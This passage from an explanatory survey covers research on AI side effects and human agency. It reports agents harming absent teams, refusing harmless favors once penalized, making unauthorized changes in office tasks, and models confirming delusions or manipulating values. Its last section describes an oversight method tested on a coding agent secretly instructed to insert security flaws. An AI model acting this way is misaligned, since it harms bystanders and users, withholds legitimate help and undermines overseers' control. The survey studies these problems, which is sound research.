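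2. It saves a copy of the resulting state.
3. For each protected goal, it looks for a way to get there with the other agent's actions. If it finds one, it checks off the goal for free. Otherwise, it has to give up the goal and pay the goal's weight.
4. It restores the saved state before it turns to the next goal.

Nothing else adds to the plan's cost, so its total cost equals its score. With weights of 1, the truck's direct route scores 3 and the careful plan scores 1. The researchers proved that the minimum-cost solutions to the rewritten problem always give the robot a plan with the lowest possible score. A simpler version handles policy side effects. It works backward from the other agent's goal to find the conditions under which the rest of that agent's plan would still succeed, then checks whether the robot's final state meets any of them.

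The robot is not penalized for its own actions, so it will take any detour that protects a goal. But it must complete its task, no matter how many goals that blocks. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* favors the reverse order, first limiting harm to the recipient of care, then using other objectives only to choose among the remaining options.

Klassen and colleagues tested their method on ten problems, including the truck problem and versions of three standard planning puzzles. The table shows their combined results.

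| What the planner minimized | Facts changed | Plans blocked, out of 52 | Goals blocked, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the task | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Changed facts | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Blocked plans | Not reported | 11 | Not reported |
| Blocked goals | Not reported | Not reported | 1 |

Ordinary planning blocked more than three-quarters of the other agents' plans but fewer than a quarter of their goals. The agents could usually still reach their goals, but only by making a new plan. A measure that assumes an ideal planner would miss most of this disruption, just as it would miss the disruption to a person who looks for a key only on its usual hook after someone has moved it.

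Reducing the number of changed facts helped much less than protecting plans or goals directly. In the truck problem, it cut the changes from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three of the animals' goals. In another problem, it blocked a goal that ordinary planning had left achievable. Klassen and colleagues caution that the numbers depend heavily on the choice of problems.

Protecting abilities also took much more computation. Ordinary planning took about half a second per problem, while planning that protected goals took 14 to 97 seconds, plus the time to rewrite the problem. When the researchers tripled the number of objects in one problem by adding irrelevant copies, the rewriting time rose from under a second to about 50 seconds. They suggest that a better implementation could reduce this.

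The method considers only what each agent could do next, not a sequence of goals. Because the planner restores the saved state each time, two people who both need the last screw would both count as able to finish their repairs. The method also assumes that nobody else acts while the robot is acting.

### From one person to many

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues followed *Be Considerate* with *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), which proposes the same rewards as a way to align an AI with people who have different values. The paper argues that a well-aligned agent should pursue its goals in ways that help to maximize the whole group's welfare, and should protect people's agency for that purpose. It has no new experiments, but it suggests two further ways to combine people's values. The members of each group could vote, or the agent could use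 the generalized Gini rule, which gives more weight to people who can expect less.

In the example with the three children, the Gini rule could give weights of 1/2 to the lowest value, 1/3 to the middle one and 1/6 to the highest. The score is −5 if the doll is in the middle and −5.33 if it is in either other place, so the robot moves it to the middle. This makes the third child walk five steps instead of two. The loss-only score would have prevented that, but the aim is now to do as well as possible for the group, which can require making one member worse off.

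The 2025 study in which assistants often reduced a bystander's empowerment is the most detailed newer test of how assistants affect other people. Yang and colleagues also worked out when such a loss must occur, whether or not the assistant intends harm. Suppose that, after discounting, an assistant takes actions that help the user and hurt the bystander 12 more times than a reference assistant would, and each one reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.5 bits. The bystander loses overall if their gains from everything else total less than 12 × 0.5 = 6 bits.

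*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents in software projects that do favors for one team and sometimes harm another team that isn't present. When the researchers added a penalty for favors that harmed the absent team, the share of favors designed as traps that caused harm fell from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. But the agents also granted fewer favors, down from 77.5 to 70.5 percent, and the success rate of the teams asking for help also fell by 7 percentage points.

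Although this penalty covers only harm, it also made agents help less. An agent that can't easily tell a harmful favor from a harmless one may refuse both. An automatic check that reported downstream errors seemed instead to help agents keep granting favors while choosing safer ways to carry them out. The test measured teams' success at particular tasks, not their ability to achieve many different goals.

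### Human agency in conversations with AI

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) studied related harms from AI assistants in conversation. In *HumanAgencyBench*, they define human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future through their own actions, and they score 25 language models on six behaviors that they expect to support it.

| Behavior | What a good reply does | Average score |
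|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for missing information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual value that the user has stated | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guides the user without giving the answer | 33.5% |
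| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or professional adviser | 33.0% |

A language model wrote the users' messages, 500 for each behavior. Another model graded each reply, starting from 10 points and deducting points for each fault on a list. To check the grading, the researchers had 468 people assess 900 replies. The grading model agreed with the average human score better than individual people agreed with the average score of the other people.

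Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest at avoiding value manipulation. Newer models weren't consistently better. Several of the latest ones asked clarifying questions far more often than older models, but scores for maintaining social boundaries fell from around 90 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models to between 12 and 24 percent for Claude 4. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores don't describe the systems in use at the end of 2026.

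The benchmark grades a single reply that nobody acts on, so it doesn't measure attainable utility. In one test, a student wants to understand a statistics problem without being told the answer, and the reply earns points for asking guiding questions. To measure the student's attainable utility, researchers would have to compare the problems the student could solve after the conversation with those the student could have solved without it. Sturgeon and colleagues recommend randomized trials that make this kind of comparison, and discourage treating the benchmark's scores as an objective measure of agency.

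In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to rate 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, the researchers mainly looked for conversations that could cause one of these problems.

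The most common severe problem, found in 0.076 percent of conversations (about one in 1,300), was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, as when the AI confirmed a delusion. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1 percent of those about software development. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, problems became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine. Users rated the conversations with these problems more favorably than average, so designers can't assume that people will object when an AI's influence is bad for them.

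Sharma and colleagues state that their definition "concerns outcomes, not capacities". Someone who sends an AI-written message that doesn't reflect their views counts as disempowered, even though they could have written their own. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because they use GPS doesn't count. Designers would count this person as having lost an ability if they calculated attainable utility with the GPS switched off. The study also has no baseline for what the same people would have believed or done without the AI.

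AI systems also cause unwanted side effects when they do office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 tasks and found changes that the user hadn't authorized in 15.2 percent of runs. This figure doesn't measure whether anyone lost an ability, because an unauthorized change may be harmless and an authorized one may leave a colleague unable to work.

### Penalties that adjust themselves

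AUP has been adapted more directly for current systems by Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Their method addresses the problem of choosing λ, the weight of the penalty. An AI agent proposes several actions, and a group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models, gives each action a score. The penalty for action a is

|q₁(a) − q₁(baseline)| + … + |qₙ(a) − qₙ(baseline)|

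where qᵢ is the score from overseer i and the baseline is a cautious action, such as doing nothing. The system chooses the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty.

After each decision, the system learns whether the action did harm and adjusts λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (harm − α)

Harm is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one, α is the rate of harm the designers will accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, one harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to undo that increase.

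Overman and Bayati proved that the long-run rate of harm can't exceed α if the baseline is harmless and every other action receives some penalty. They tested the method on a coding agent with secret instructions to insert security flaws, and on text-based adventure games with moral choices. The rates of harm were generally close to the targets, and the agents achieved more than they would have by always choosing the baseline.

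In the coding test, the overseers rated how suspicious each change looked, and in the games they rated qualities such as honesty and fairness. They didn't score anyone's ability to achieve goals. Designers could use a person's attainable utilities as the scores, since the method accepts any number, but Overman and Bayati didn't test this.

The penalty is also symmetric, so if the scores were a person's abilities, the method would discourage help as much as harm.

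Switching to a one-sided penalty could break the guarantee, because a harmful action that lowered no score would have no penalty, and raising λ would never stop it. Another result in the paper is that a high enough λ excludes all harmful actions if each has a penalty above some fixed minimum. A one-sided version could therefore keep the guarantee if every harmful action lowered at least one score enough to exceed that minimum. In a person-measured version, the auxiliary goals would have to cover every kind of harm the designers want to control.

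The system also needs feedback about harm reasonably soon. A flaw in a program is easier to detect in time than a lost ability, which people may not notice until they need it. Because the method controls an average rate, Overman and Bayati consider it poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.
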